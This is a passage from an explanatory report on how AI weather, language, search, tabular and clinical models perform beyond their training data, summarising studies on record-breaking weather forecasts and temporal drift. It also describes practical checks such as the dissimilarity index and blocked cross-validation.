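Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 °C, and the record is 41 °C. One forecaster always predicts the average, 40 °C. Another always predicts 43 °C. A third picks one of the five temperatures at random, much as a single run of a physical model gives one possible outcome. The table shows their errors in degrees. The typical error is the root-mean-square error.

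| Forecast | Average error, all days | Typical error, all days | Average error, record days | Typical error, record days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40 °C | 0 | 2.8 | 3 too low | 3.2 |
| Always 43 °C | 3 too high | 4.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| One of the five at random | 0 | 4.0 | 3 too low | 4.2 |

On record days the temperature is 42 or 44 °C, so the ideal average forecast is 3 degrees too low. If the test is limited to days more than 2 degrees above the record, only the 44 °C days remain, and the forecast is 4 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin above the record, even though the forecaster has no upper limit on its forecasts and uses all the available information.

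In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove that this happens in general. For any given state of knowledge, the average outcome above a threshold is higher than the overall average and cannot fall as the threshold rises. Underestimation that grows with the margin is therefore not enough to show that a model has a ceiling.

A test of this kind can also reward bad forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulates a forecaster who adds 2.5 to every ideal forecast. This raised the average absolute error from 0.64 to 2.51 over all cases, but lowered it from 1.35 to 1.16 on the highest 5% of outcomes.

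Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and ran additional checks. In one, they used only cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors than GraphCast. It also had fewer false alarms when the two correctly predicted the same share of records.

Selection alone cannot explain the advantage of HRES. In the example, the forecaster who picks at random is also 3 degrees too low on record days, and has a larger typical error than the one who always predicts the average. If HRES were one random outcome based on the same information as the AI forecasts, it should have done worse than a good average forecast. It must have had better information, been more inclined to predict extremes, or been compared on more favourable terms.

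### Scores that count false alarms

A fair score has to include days without a record, so that a forecaster who always predicts one is penalised for false alarms. The Brier score does this for probability forecasts by squaring the difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. In the example, the correct probability is 40%, which scores 0.36 on record days and 0.16 on other days, or 0.24 on average. A forecaster who is always certain of a record scores 0 on record days but 1 on other days, or 0.6 on average.

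Van Velthoven and colleagues also used a score that takes account of how extreme the weather was, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score. For heat it is

score = ∫ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz, from the record upwards

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *z*, and *x* is the actual temperature. The term 1(x ≤ z) equals 1 if *x* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. On a day without a record, the correct forecast in the example gives a 40% chance of exceeding any temperature between 41 and 42 °C, and a 20% chance for any temperature between 42 and 44 °C. Its score is therefore 0.4² × 1 + 0.2² × 2 = 0.24.

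| Forecast | No record | 42 °C | 44 °C | Average, record days | Average, all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for each of the five temperatures | 0.24 | 0.44 | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.56 |
| Certain of 43 °C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Certain of 40 °C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 |

The forecaster who is certain of 43 °C scores slightly better on record days but much worse over all days. With either score, forecasters get the best expected result over all days by reporting the probabilities they believe.

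### Probabilistic models on the records of 2022

In October 2026, Van Velthoven and colleagues reported tests of four AI models that produce an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes. They compared ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a lightweight version of GenCast, with IFS-ENS, the European centre's physics-based ensemble. The tests covered land in 2022, used a coarser grid than Zhang and colleagues', and defined records relative to 1979 to 2021.

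For forecasts two days ahead, the four AI models' threshold-weighted scores for heat records were 18% to 34% better than those of IFS-ENS. The researchers then raised the threshold above the old record in steps, measured in standard deviations of that month's highest temperature from year to year. For example, if the July record is 40 °C and the standard deviation is 1.5 °C, a threshold two standard deviations above the record is 43 °C. At two standard deviations, the AI models' scores were 55% to 62% better. Only 28 of the 5,129 heat records in the test were this extreme, and some may have come from the same heatwave.

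The advantage was smaller in longer forecasts. Ten days ahead, it was 2% to 10% at the heat record. For cold records two days ahead, it was 34% to 41%, and for cold two standard deviations beyond the record, 20% to 42%.

For wind forecasts two days ahead, three of the models beat IFS-ENS by 16% to 19% at the record, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, only ArchesWeatherGen still had a better threshold-weighted score than IFS-ENS.

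Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, also found that AI models were better at forecasting record heat. Three days ahead, the Brier scores for heat records in 2022 were 24% better for WeatherNext 2 and 21% better for WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast, than for the physical ensemble IFS-ENS. Weather services usually correct a physical ensemble for its known errors, so the researchers also tested a corrected version of IFS-ENS, which improved on the original by 14%.

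Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every outcome in the physical ensemble, IFS-ENS, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. The statistical correction reduced the IFS-ENS share to between 9% and 16%, about the same as the AI models' shares.

Wessel and colleagues defined records using data up to 2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. Its training data therefore included the 2021 heatwave in north-western North America, which broke some local records by up to 5 °C. A day in 2022 could count as a record in this test but still be cooler than a day in the training data for the same place. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records up to 2021.

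### How much of the gain comes from days without a record

Much of the improvement in heat forecasts came from days without a record. In forecasts made two days ahead, these days accounted for about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage at the record and 54% to 58% of the other three models' advantage.

For heat two standard deviations beyond the record, three of the four AI models scored worse than IFS-ENS on the 28 cases that occurred. Their better overall scores came entirely from assigning less probability to such heat when it did not happen. IFS-ENS predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, U-Cast and GenCast-mini more than twice as often, and ArchesWeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 about two-thirds as often.

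The 55% to 62% advantage is weak evidence that the models can extrapolate, because avoiding false alarms does not show that a model can predict how hot an unprecedented day will be. Avoiding false alarms is still a useful skill, since people may ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

The results for cold are more convincing on this point. All four AI models scored better than IFS-ENS on the 203 cold cases two standard deviations beyond the record. WeatherNext 2 had an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.74 for IFS-ENS.

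### Rankings that change with the reference data

Researchers score forecasts against different estimates of past weather, including ERA5 and the European centre's operational analysis, which provides the starting point for each HRES forecast. The two estimates often disagree about records. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

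In their main test, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5, and scored HRES against its own analysis. This is common practice because it avoids penalising a model for differences between the two estimates. Van Velthoven and colleagues retested the same kinds of forecast on a coarser grid, scoring every model against both ERA5 and the HRES analysis. The table shows typical errors in two-day forecasts of the 2020 records in ERA5.

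| Model | Heat, scored on ERA5 | Heat, scored on the analysis | Wind, scored on ERA5 | Wind, scored on the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat records, the AI models are more accurate than HRES when scored against ERA5 but less accurate when scored against the analysis. The AI errors barely change between the two references, while the HRES error more than doubles against ERA5. The ranking also reverses for cold records. For heat, it reverses even among cases where both HRES and an AI model predicted a record, so selecting cases by outcome cannot be the cause.

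Zhang and colleagues had also compared HRES with operational AI models, and HRES performed better. Their only reference was the operational analysis, which favours HRES for temperature in this retest. HRES's smaller errors on wind records are less likely to be due to the choice of reference, because they appear with both references.

The newer models' results also depend on which dataset they are scored against. Three of Van Velthoven and colleagues' four models were trained on ERA5 alone. When scored on the operational analysis, they generally did worse than IFS-ENS at the heat record, although most beat it at higher thresholds. The operational models that Wessel and colleagues tested did better on the analysis, where they clearly beat IFS-ENS. Against ERA5, their results were mixed, and IFS-ENS had the better Brier score for heat records three days ahead.

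To check the estimates, Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 weather stations, using each station's own records. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than that of IFS-ENS, and WeatherGen's was 7% better. At three and a half days, the advantages were 19% and 16%. Both reconstructions use station readings, but neither AI model was trained directly on those readings. The station comparison is the best evidence that the AI advantage for heat does not depend entirely on the choice of reference. Records were still difficult to predict, and 50% to 52% of the station records were hotter than every outcome in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for IFS-ENS.

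### Whether the older models contained useful information

A forecast can be too moderate and still be informative. If forecasts of 38 °C have often preceded days of 41 °C, a forecaster can learn to treat a 38 °C forecast as a warning of hotter weather. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to compare deterministic models. It converted each model's forecasts into probabilities based on what had followed them, requiring that a higher forecast never imply lower temperatures. After this conversion, GraphCast beat HRES on 2020 records for every variable and lead time tested.

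This result shows how much information the forecasts contained, not how well a forecaster could have used it in advance, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same data on which they scored the forecasts. If they had fitted it to earlier data, it would have given every new record a probability of zero, because it can only predict outcomes that appear in the data used to fit it.

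A parallel study, which Zhang co-wrote with three of these researchers, helps to reconcile the findings. It used records from 2022 and scored all the models against the same analysis they started from. HRES did better when the test included only observed records. When it included all cases and converted forecasts into probabilities, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. The AI models predicted records less often than HRES, so most of their errors were misses, while most of HRES's were false alarms. The rankings differed mainly because the models' forecasts were biased in different ways, not because some models were much better at predicting which days would be extreme.

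Wessel and colleagues explain HRES's success differently. They argue that HRES is a single simulation that does not shrink towards the average, so comparing it with an AI model's average forecast is unfair. On heat records, HRES was above its own ensemble's average more than 80% of the time. A random run would be above it only about half the time, so HRES must have had extra information or a bias towards heat. One possible source is its close relationship to the analysis the researchers used as the truth.

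### Tropical cyclones

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares three probabilistic AI models with IFS-ENS on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than IFS-ENS for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough data to score. GenCast did so for 68% of 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, and FourCastNet 3 for 58%.

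The AI models were less successful at predicting strength. In 2025, FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while IFS-ENS was closer to the operational analysis. Even so, the AI models reproduced the usual link between low pressure and strong wind quite well, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the analysis.

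The study included only real storms, so it could not count false alarms. It also included any storm that reached hurricane strength, not just record-breaking ones. Unlike the experiment that removed strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data, it therefore provides little evidence about storms stronger than any in the training data.

### What local records can establish

Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that a model may forecast a local record well because it has learned from similar weather elsewhere, as GraphCast may have done with the rain in Dubai. They also note that a weather pattern can be unfamiliar without breaking any record.

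Zhang and colleagues found that three widely used deterministic models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, even though the models did well on average. This matters to anyone who bases warnings directly on their forecasts. The study did not show that AI weather models are unable to predict values beyond past records. In the 2020 retest, GraphCast's two-day forecasts exceeded the local heat record 3,888 times, and about 74% of these predictions were correct according to ERA5. This rules out a strict limit at the local record, but GraphCast may still have a weaker tendency to keep forecasts below it, since it caught only about 34% of the heat records.

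The replies showed that newer AI ensembles can give better probabilities of record heat than the leading physics-based ensemble of 2022. The evidence for cold is also favourable but comes from one of the two studies, and the evidence for wind is mixed. Neither study shows that AI models can forecast weather more extreme than anything in their global training data, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reports that Zhang and his colleague Sebastian Engelke are now testing probabilistic models and suspect they will find similar limits.

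In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. The newer results weaken that claim about forecast quality, at least for heat. But most AI weather models still depend on physics-based systems for their starting conditions, though some now forecast directly from observations.

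## Models in use after their training data end: text, records and medicine

Developers often train a model once and keep it in use for months or years. People ask language models about recent events, banks score new loan applicants, and hospitals adopt risk scores developed elsewhere. A fall in accuracy is easy to observe in these cases, but a misleading embedding is only one possible cause.

### How a text model places a new name

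A modern text model always produces a vector for a new name, whereas a model that stores one fitted vector per entity has none for it. Suppose the bicycle scheme launches a discount for night workers called Moonpass, and a customer types "Does Moonpass cover Sundays?" into the help page. The search's text model first splits the question into fragments from a fixed list, such as "moon" and "pass". It then looks up each fragment's vector from training. Text about the night sky shaped the vector for "moon", and text about tickets, exams and mountains shaped the one for "pass". The network's layers adjust each vector according to the surrounding words, so "cover Sundays" strengthens the sense of "pass" as a ticket. Finally, the model combines the adjusted vectors, often by averaging, into one embedding for the whole question.

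That embedding will probably lie close to a page about weekend tickets. The correct page, "Half-price rides for night workers", may be further away if it doesn't use the new name. If it does use the name, the same fragments contribute to its embedding, and the search may succeed even though the name never appeared in training.

An old word can also gain a new meaning. In November 2021, the World Health Organization named a coronavirus variant Omicron. Models trained on earlier text had learned the word mainly as a Greek letter. In "Omicron cases are rising", the other words move its vector towards disease, but in a search for "omicron" alone, the vector stays near those of other Greek letters. Studies of ageing text models usually measure overall accuracy, so they don't measure how many errors come from new meanings.

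### Language models on later text

In 2021, Lazaridou and colleagues found that language models did worse on text written longer after their training period. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on questions about changing laws, summarises that result and several later ones. Newer models are more capable, but their performance on questions about the future often declines faster. In another test, eight language models did much worse on medical questions requiring up-to-date verdicts, and often gave the outdated answer. This is a relation shift, because the question stays the same while the correct answer changes.

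Scores can also fall because later text is harder to predict, even for a model trained on it. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, separated this effect from ageing. They trained a small language model on each year of web text, tested it on every year, and calculated

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Excess loss is how much higher a model's loss is on text from a given year than the loss of a model trained on that year. For example, if a 2014 model had a loss of 3.2 on text from 2020 and a 2020 model had a loss of 3.0, the excess would be 0.2. In all three text collections tested, excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the years, and it grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text. Each model learned from a single year of text, while commercial models learn from many, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect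 more reliably than its size.

Thomas and colleagues also embedded documents from each year with a fixed model. The average embedding moved steadily away from its 2013 position, which indicates an input shift. Some of this shift may come from changes in how the data were collected rather than in what people write. The mix of topics changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage.

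Accuracy does not always fall on newer data. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse at predicting citations for more recent scientific papers, but better at answering questions about more recent news. The news test ended in 2020, years before the models' release, so scores can vary with the date even inside the training range. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did.

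Models that use embeddings learned from broad data may lose accuracy more slowly over time than models trained for one task. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) tested models on school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts from periods after their training data. The models that were most accurate within the training period lost accuracy fastest, while frozen, pretrained encoders declined more gradually. But some of those encoders had probably been pretrained on photographs or text from the later periods, so part of their advantage may come from a wider training range.

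### Searching a changed collection

Search systems that use embeddings could become outdated in the same way. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes their representation of meaning as fixed at training and warns of a "silent degradation" as language and documents change.

In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) found less damage than this warning might suggest. They used 203 programmers' questions about LangChain, a software toolkit, to search the October 2024 and October 2025 versions of a collection of code and documentation. LangChain's own part of the collection shrank by 67% in that year. The table gives results for three embedding models and BM25, an older method that matches words without embeddings. The ranking score is higher when the first ten results are relevant and cover different facts. Recall is the share of all relevant passages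 that appear in the first 50 results.

| Method | Ranking score, 2024 | Ranking score, 2025 | Recall, 2024 | Recall, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.503 | 0.480 | 0.432 | 0.424 |
| E5 Mistral | 0.464 | 0.434 | 0.395 | 0.388 |
| Jina v4 | 0.408 | 0.417 | 0.381 | 0.379 |
| BM25 | 0.228 | 0.187 | 0.170 | 0.154 |

The ranking score fell for 12 of the 14 methods tested, mostly by a small amount, and recall fell for only six. The order of the methods hardly changed. BM25's ranking score fell by 18%, the largest proportional drop. BM25 has no embedding that could go out of date, so changes in the documents must have made the task harder for it. Those changes may also explain the embedding models' smaller losses.

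The test was also fairly undemanding. All the questions dated from 2024 or earlier, so none concerned a product released since. The collection still supported all but one of the 640 facts needed to answer them, often because the material had moved to another project's documentation. Some of the embedding models, including Qwen3's, came out in 2025, and their training data may extend beyond the first snapshot.

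### How far embeddings encode time

Embeddings can contain information about dates without being trained to. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) subtracted the embeddings of a few early texts from those of a few late ones to get a direction that represents time. They then ranked other texts by the cosine between each text's embedding and this direction.

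One model's ranking of annual speeches by US presidents from 1988 to 2019 had a Kendall correlation of 0.79 with their chronological order, which means that about 90% of all pairs of speeches were in the right order. Another model had a correlation of only 0.59. The method also worked on daily news from 2020 to 2025, but only for dates between the early and late examples. When the researchers built the direction from past articles and applied it to later ones, the scores did not continue along the same line. They conclude that the direction reflects the changing topics of a particular period, not a general scale of time. Such an embedding could help date a text within the training range, but it would be a poor guide to how far a new text lies beyond that range.

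Search systems also seem to make too little use of dates. Questions about who led a company in 2007 and in 2010 have almost the same wording, so their embeddings may be close even when the answers differ. *TEMPS* (2026) added a separate measure of how well the times in a question and a document match. On average, this ranked the first correct document higher for every embedding model and dataset tested, but on one dataset the top five results as a whole became worse.

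### Tables split by date

For tables of records, researchers can compare a random split with a split by date, in which every test row is later than the training rows, but public datasets often lack the dates this requires. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 commonly used datasets. They found 53 that were sound and might change over time, but only 15 had the dates needed for such a split.

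Rubachev and colleagues assembled eight industrial datasets with dates, on subjects such as loan defaults, house prices and delivery times. Random splits generally gave better scores than splits by date and changed the ranking of the models. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, had a smaller lead over neural networks when the test rows came later than the training rows. On the loan data, errors fell over time even though the data had shifted. Rubachev and colleagues explain that later outcomes can be easier to predict, and that a model trained on data from the later period would have done better still. Stable accuracy therefore does not prove that a model is still up to date, which is why Thomas and colleagues compared each model with one trained on the test year.

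In *Aeolus* (2025), seven neural networks that predicted flight delays had an average AUC of 0.639 with a random split and 0.582 with a split by date. The model that ranked second with the random split ranked sixth with the split by date. The data covered only the first half of June 2024, so the test period was about three days. A random split puts flights from the same day in both the training and test sets, and a storm that delays some of them will delay others. The gap may therefore reflect this shared information more than any lasting change in air traffic.

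Models that predict from similar past rows should be especially vulnerable when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, because the old rows carry outdated outcomes. In the TabReD tests, such models lost the advantage they had shown on earlier datasets. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that old rows may have become less useful, and that the many overlapping or irrelevant columns may have made good neighbours harder to find.

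Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, tested the effect of the training data's age more directly. They kept the test rows the same and used training rows closer to them in time. This improved results by 2.19% for ModernNCA, which predicts from neighbours in a learned embedding space, and by about 1.3% on average for two other neural networks. Recent data helped every model, so outdated neighbours can explain only part of the loss in performance.

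Cai and Ye also compared a set of insurance records with one network's embeddings of them. The raw data showed weekly and yearly cycles and a long-term trend. The embeddings separated weekdays from weekends but had lost most of the other patterns. Adding the date as sines and cosines of daily, weekly, monthly and yearly cycles, together with a trend, restored much of this structure. This improved a simple network by 1.31% and ModernNCA by 0.30%, but made almost no difference to a third model. Adding the date as a single number slightly reduced accuracy.

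In *TabDivER*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it "retrieval drift" when rows remain similar but their outcomes diverge. They tried to reduce its effects by giving pretrained models a more varied set of past rows. On six of the TabReD datasets, this raised the accuracy of TabDPT, which normally uses the nearest rows, from 84.6% to 85.9%. It slightly reduced the accuracy of two other models. TabDPT gained slightly more, 1.5 percentage points, on 72 ordinary datasets that were not split by date. The gain on TabReD is therefore weak evidence that outdated neighbours had caused the errors.

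*Beyond IID* (2026), a larger successor to TabReD, compared 11 models on 142 datasets and found that splits by date are not a special weakness of pretrained table models such as TabPFN. Pretrained models at first appeared to do worse when the test rows were later than the training rows, but 57% of the datasets split by date had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. After the researchers allowed for size, the effect of splitting by date was no longer significant. Very large datasets and held-out groups, such as unseen hospitals or customers, remained difficult. These results concern how pretrained models rank against others, so all the models could still lose accuracy over time. Some of the researchers also helped develop the pretrained models tested.

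A smaller study, *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), measured how much performance dropped under changes such as a new region or socioeconomic group. Every pretrained model did worse, by 0.003 to 0.060.

According to *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), changes over time in tables are mostly relation shifts. As with the bus strike, whether a change counts as a relation shift depends partly on which columns the table includes.

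### Clinical models at a new hospital

Suppose a model uses blood glucose to predict complications in pregnancy. An input shift occurs if a new hospital treats more women with diabetes, and a relation shift occurs if its treatment makes high glucose less dangerous. The hospital may also record the same facts differently. A reading of 7 millimoles per litre is the same as 126 milligrams per decilitre, but a model built for the first unit would treat 126 as an impossible value. A change of units looks like an input shift, while a different definition of "high risk" looks like a relation shift. Any of these changes can lower the AUC, so the AUC alone cannot identify the cause.

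Yesil (2026), in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*, summarises a test of a model that predicts maternal health risks. Its AUC was 0.964 on data like its training data and 0.865 on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria. Its calibration error, the typical gap between the predicted risk and the observed frequency, rose from 0.045 to 0.234. The model still ranked patients fairly well, but a doctor could not rely on its percentages. A different rate of high-risk pregnancies, or a different definition of them, could produce this pattern.

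Among the third of patients with the highest glucose, the AUC was only 0.581, and its margin of error included 0.5. Part of that drop is expected, because patients with similar glucose levels are harder to rank than a mixed group.

The choice of training data affected performance about as much as the move to Nigeria did. In Nigeria, a version trained on one public source kept an AUC of 0.920, while one trained on another reached 0.816. The main model combined random forests, boosted trees and a support vector machine. None of these learns an embedding as a neural network does, so a faulty learned embedding cannot explain the model's loss of accuracy.

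A neural network for predicting liver injury in children with pneumonia also did worse at another hospital. Yesil (2026), in *Childhood Pneumonia AI Fails External Validation Test*, reports an AUC of 0.914 on the training data, 0.829 on withheld patients and 0.755 on 640 patients from the other hospital. The drop from 0.914 to 0.829 is a sign of overfitting. Only the further drop to 0.755 could be due to the change of hospital, because the withheld patients came from the same hospital as the training data.

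Even that drop of 0.074 could be partly or wholly due to chance. Liver injury affected 55 of the 1,321 children in the study, or 4.2%. At the same rate, the 640 patients would include about 27 cases. By a standard formula, the margin of error of their AUC would then be about 0.11 in either direction, which is larger than the drop.

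## Checks a researcher can run

No single check catches every way a model can fail on new cases. A researcher can start with checks that need only the inputs, then test the model on past outcomes. Tests on outcomes from the new conditions are the most informative, but they come last because those outcomes are usually the slowest to arrive.

### Write down the intended use

Before running any test, the researcher should write down when and where people will use the model, what values each input may take, who will supply the inputs and how large an error the users can tolerate. The note should also list known changes, such as planned cycle lanes. For the bicycle scheme, it might say that staff will use the model every evening in 2027 to decide how many bicycles to put out, and that temperatures will come from the public weather forecast and range from −5 to 38 °C. The records contain measured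 temperatures between 10 and 30 °C, so the researcher can already tell that the model will have to extrapolate in temperature and that errors in the weather forecast will add to its own.

Map-makers often skip this step. Meyer and Pebesma (2021) point out in *Predicting into unknown space?* that one world map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) gives predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although its training data include nothing from either region. Such maps often leave out Antarctica, probably because any expert can see that the model does not apply there. Other gaps are harder to see, such as a valley whose temperature and rainfall are each ordinary but never occur together in the training data.

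*To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) suggests reporting, for each new case, whether the model extrapolates, in which inputs, and how far. The researcher can do much of this in advance by writing down the model's range of use, but that range cannot include changes nobody expects.

### Measure how well the training data cover the new cases

A coverage check needs the new inputs but no outcomes. The simplest version measures the distance from a new case to the nearest training case. Raw distances depend on the units, however, and give a useless input as much weight as a vital one. Meyer and Pebesma's dissimilarity index (DI) corrects for both:

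DI = d / d̄, with d = min_i √( Σ_j [ w_j (x_j − x_ij) / σ_j ]² )

Here x_j is the new case's value for input *j*, x_ij is the value for training case *i*, and σ_j is the input's standard deviation in the training data. The weight w_j is the input's importance in the trained model, measured, for example, by how much the error grows when someone shuffles that input's values. The minimum selects the nearest training case, and d̄ is the average distance between all pairs of training cases.

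Suppose the bicycle model uses temperature, with a standard deviation of 5 °C and a weight of 3, and rainfall, with a standard deviation of 4 mm and a weight of 1. The average distance between training days is 3.7. A new day has a temperature of 38 °C, and the nearest training day was 8 °C cooler and had 2 mm more rain. The distance between them is √((3 × 8/5)² + (1 × 2/4)²), or 4.83, and dividing by 3.7 gives an index of 1.30. A day only 1 °C hotter than its nearest training day, with the same rainfall, would have an index of 0.16.

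To set a threshold for the index, the researcher also calculates it for every training case, using the nearest neighbour from a different fold. Folds are the parts of the data that cross-validation withholds in turn. The threshold is the largest value left after removing outliers, which are values that exceed the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.05 and 0.15, the threshold can be at most 0.30. The cross-validation error should hold on average for cases at or below the threshold. These cases make up the "area of applicability", and the 38 °C day is far outside it.

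Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated maps of Europe, for which they knew the true value everywhere. The errors of their random forests matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area of applicability, but were much larger outside it. In one case with 50 training points, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. The disagreement among a forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, followed a different pattern from the true errors.

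These simulations suit the method because the outcome was a clear function of the climate inputs and missing coverage was the main source of error. Real data may lack important inputs. A high index means only that the outcome is unknown, and a model may still happen to predict it correctly. In a preprint of the paper, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) add that taking the logarithm of an input would not change a random forest's predictions but could greatly change the area of applicability. The index also does not change when there is a relation shift.

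One isolated training case is enough to give a new case a low dissimilarity index, so Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, count how many training cases lie within the threshold distance. In two simulations, they used each measure to estimate the model's error at different levels of coverage and compared the estimates with the true errors. R² was 0.57 and 0.40 for the index, and 0.74 and 0.71 for the count. On a map of plant species in South America, the western Amazon had a low index but also low counts, so the predictions there depended on very few similar sites.

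**Distances between embeddings.** Distances between raw photographs or texts mean little, so researchers often measure distances between embeddings instead. This check can miss a new case if the model has feature collapse. If the bicycle model gives all wet days almost the same embedding, the first snowy day's embedding may be close to theirs, so the day would appear well covered by the training data.

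It helps to measure how far a case is from the training data both in its inputs and in its embedding. If the inputs are far away but the embedding is close, the model has either correctly ignored an irrelevant difference or lost an important one. The distances cannot show which, so the researcher has to examine those cases individually.

Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson (2025), in *Generalization is not a universal guarantee*, combine three measures in a score called SAGE. They train a separate network that compresses each case into a short embedding, rebuilds the original from it and also performs the task, such as naming a digit. For each new case they record the average distance to the nearest training embeddings, the error in the rebuilt version and the network's lack of confidence in its answer. They then find the share of training cases with a more extreme value on each measure. The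 score is the geometric mean of the three shares:

SAGE = (p_distance × p_rebuilding × p_confidence)^(1/3)

If 40% of training cases are further from their neighbours than the case being tested, 50% have a larger reconstruction error and 2% have lower confidence, the score is (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.02)^(1/3), or about 0.16. A case more extreme than every training case on even one measure scores 0.

One measure can detect unusual inputs that another misses. Blurring small colour photographs made them easier to reconstruct than the originals, but increased their distance from the training embeddings and lowered the network's confidence. The network's confidence was full for images of pure noise, but their distances and reconstruction errors were large. For handwritten digits, the average score was 0.44 on ordinary test images and 0.075 on images that had been flipped, blurred, stretched or otherwise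 altered.

A network trained to rebuild its inputs may still lose important differences between them in its embedding. Charpentier and colleagues found that some features could collapse completely in such networks. In Munson's comparison of extrapolation detectors, separate detectors were more reliable than signals taken from the classifier itself, but Munson recommends combining the two.

### Match the test to the use

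A test on withheld data estimates a model's error only for cases that relate to the training data in the same way as the withheld cases. A random split is a suitable test of filling in missing days in the bicycle records, because each missing day has recorded days on either side. It is too easy a test of predictions for a new city or a new year.

Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) compare ways to split data into training and test sets in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*. In one case, they modelled the habitat choices of 43 elk that wore satellite collars in Alberta. When they split the recorded positions at random, every elk appeared in both the training and the test data, and the model seemed outstanding. When they withheld whole animals from training, its performance was lower and varied much more. Withholding groups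 of elk whose home ranges did not overlap made no further difference, so separating the individuals was enough.

Ecologists call this kind of held-out group test "blocking". Blocked scores are usually worse than random ones, but that alone does not make them more accurate. Roberts and colleagues checked their accuracy by simulating 100 landscapes with species whose true distribution they knew. Random splits underestimated the error on new landscapes, while blocked splits came much closer to it. The blocks had to be substantially wider than the distance over which the model's errors resembled one another, about 10 grid cells in this case.

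Blocking can also make a test too hard. If the engineer withholds all the summers, the model has to predict hot days without having been trained on any, although the scheme's real records contain plenty. Roberts and colleagues advise using blocks no larger than necessary and keeping the range of inputs similar across them, unless the aim is to test extrapolation.

A researcher can also choose test data that are about as far from the training data as the cases the model will be used on. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, mapped plant species across South America from clustered survey sites. Most of the continent was much further from a survey site than the sites were from one another. They therefore chose folds in which the distances between test and training sites resembled those between the map's locations and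 the training sites. R² was 0.71 with random folds and 0.47 with matched folds.

The lower figure is probably more realistic, but nobody knew the true values across the continent. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased estimate needs a random sample of the whole mapped area, which ecologists rarely have. They also cite criticism that spatial blocking can mislead when the training sites are spread randomly or evenly.

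To test predictions about the future, the researcher should use a forward split (by date), which Oliveira, Torgo and Santos Costa call a "last-block" procedure. If the model will forecast three months ahead, the split should also include a three-month gap between the training and test periods. A forward test can detect input and relation shifts that happened before the data ended, but not later ones. For predictions decades ahead, a simulated future may be the only source of test cases.

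### Test just past the boundary

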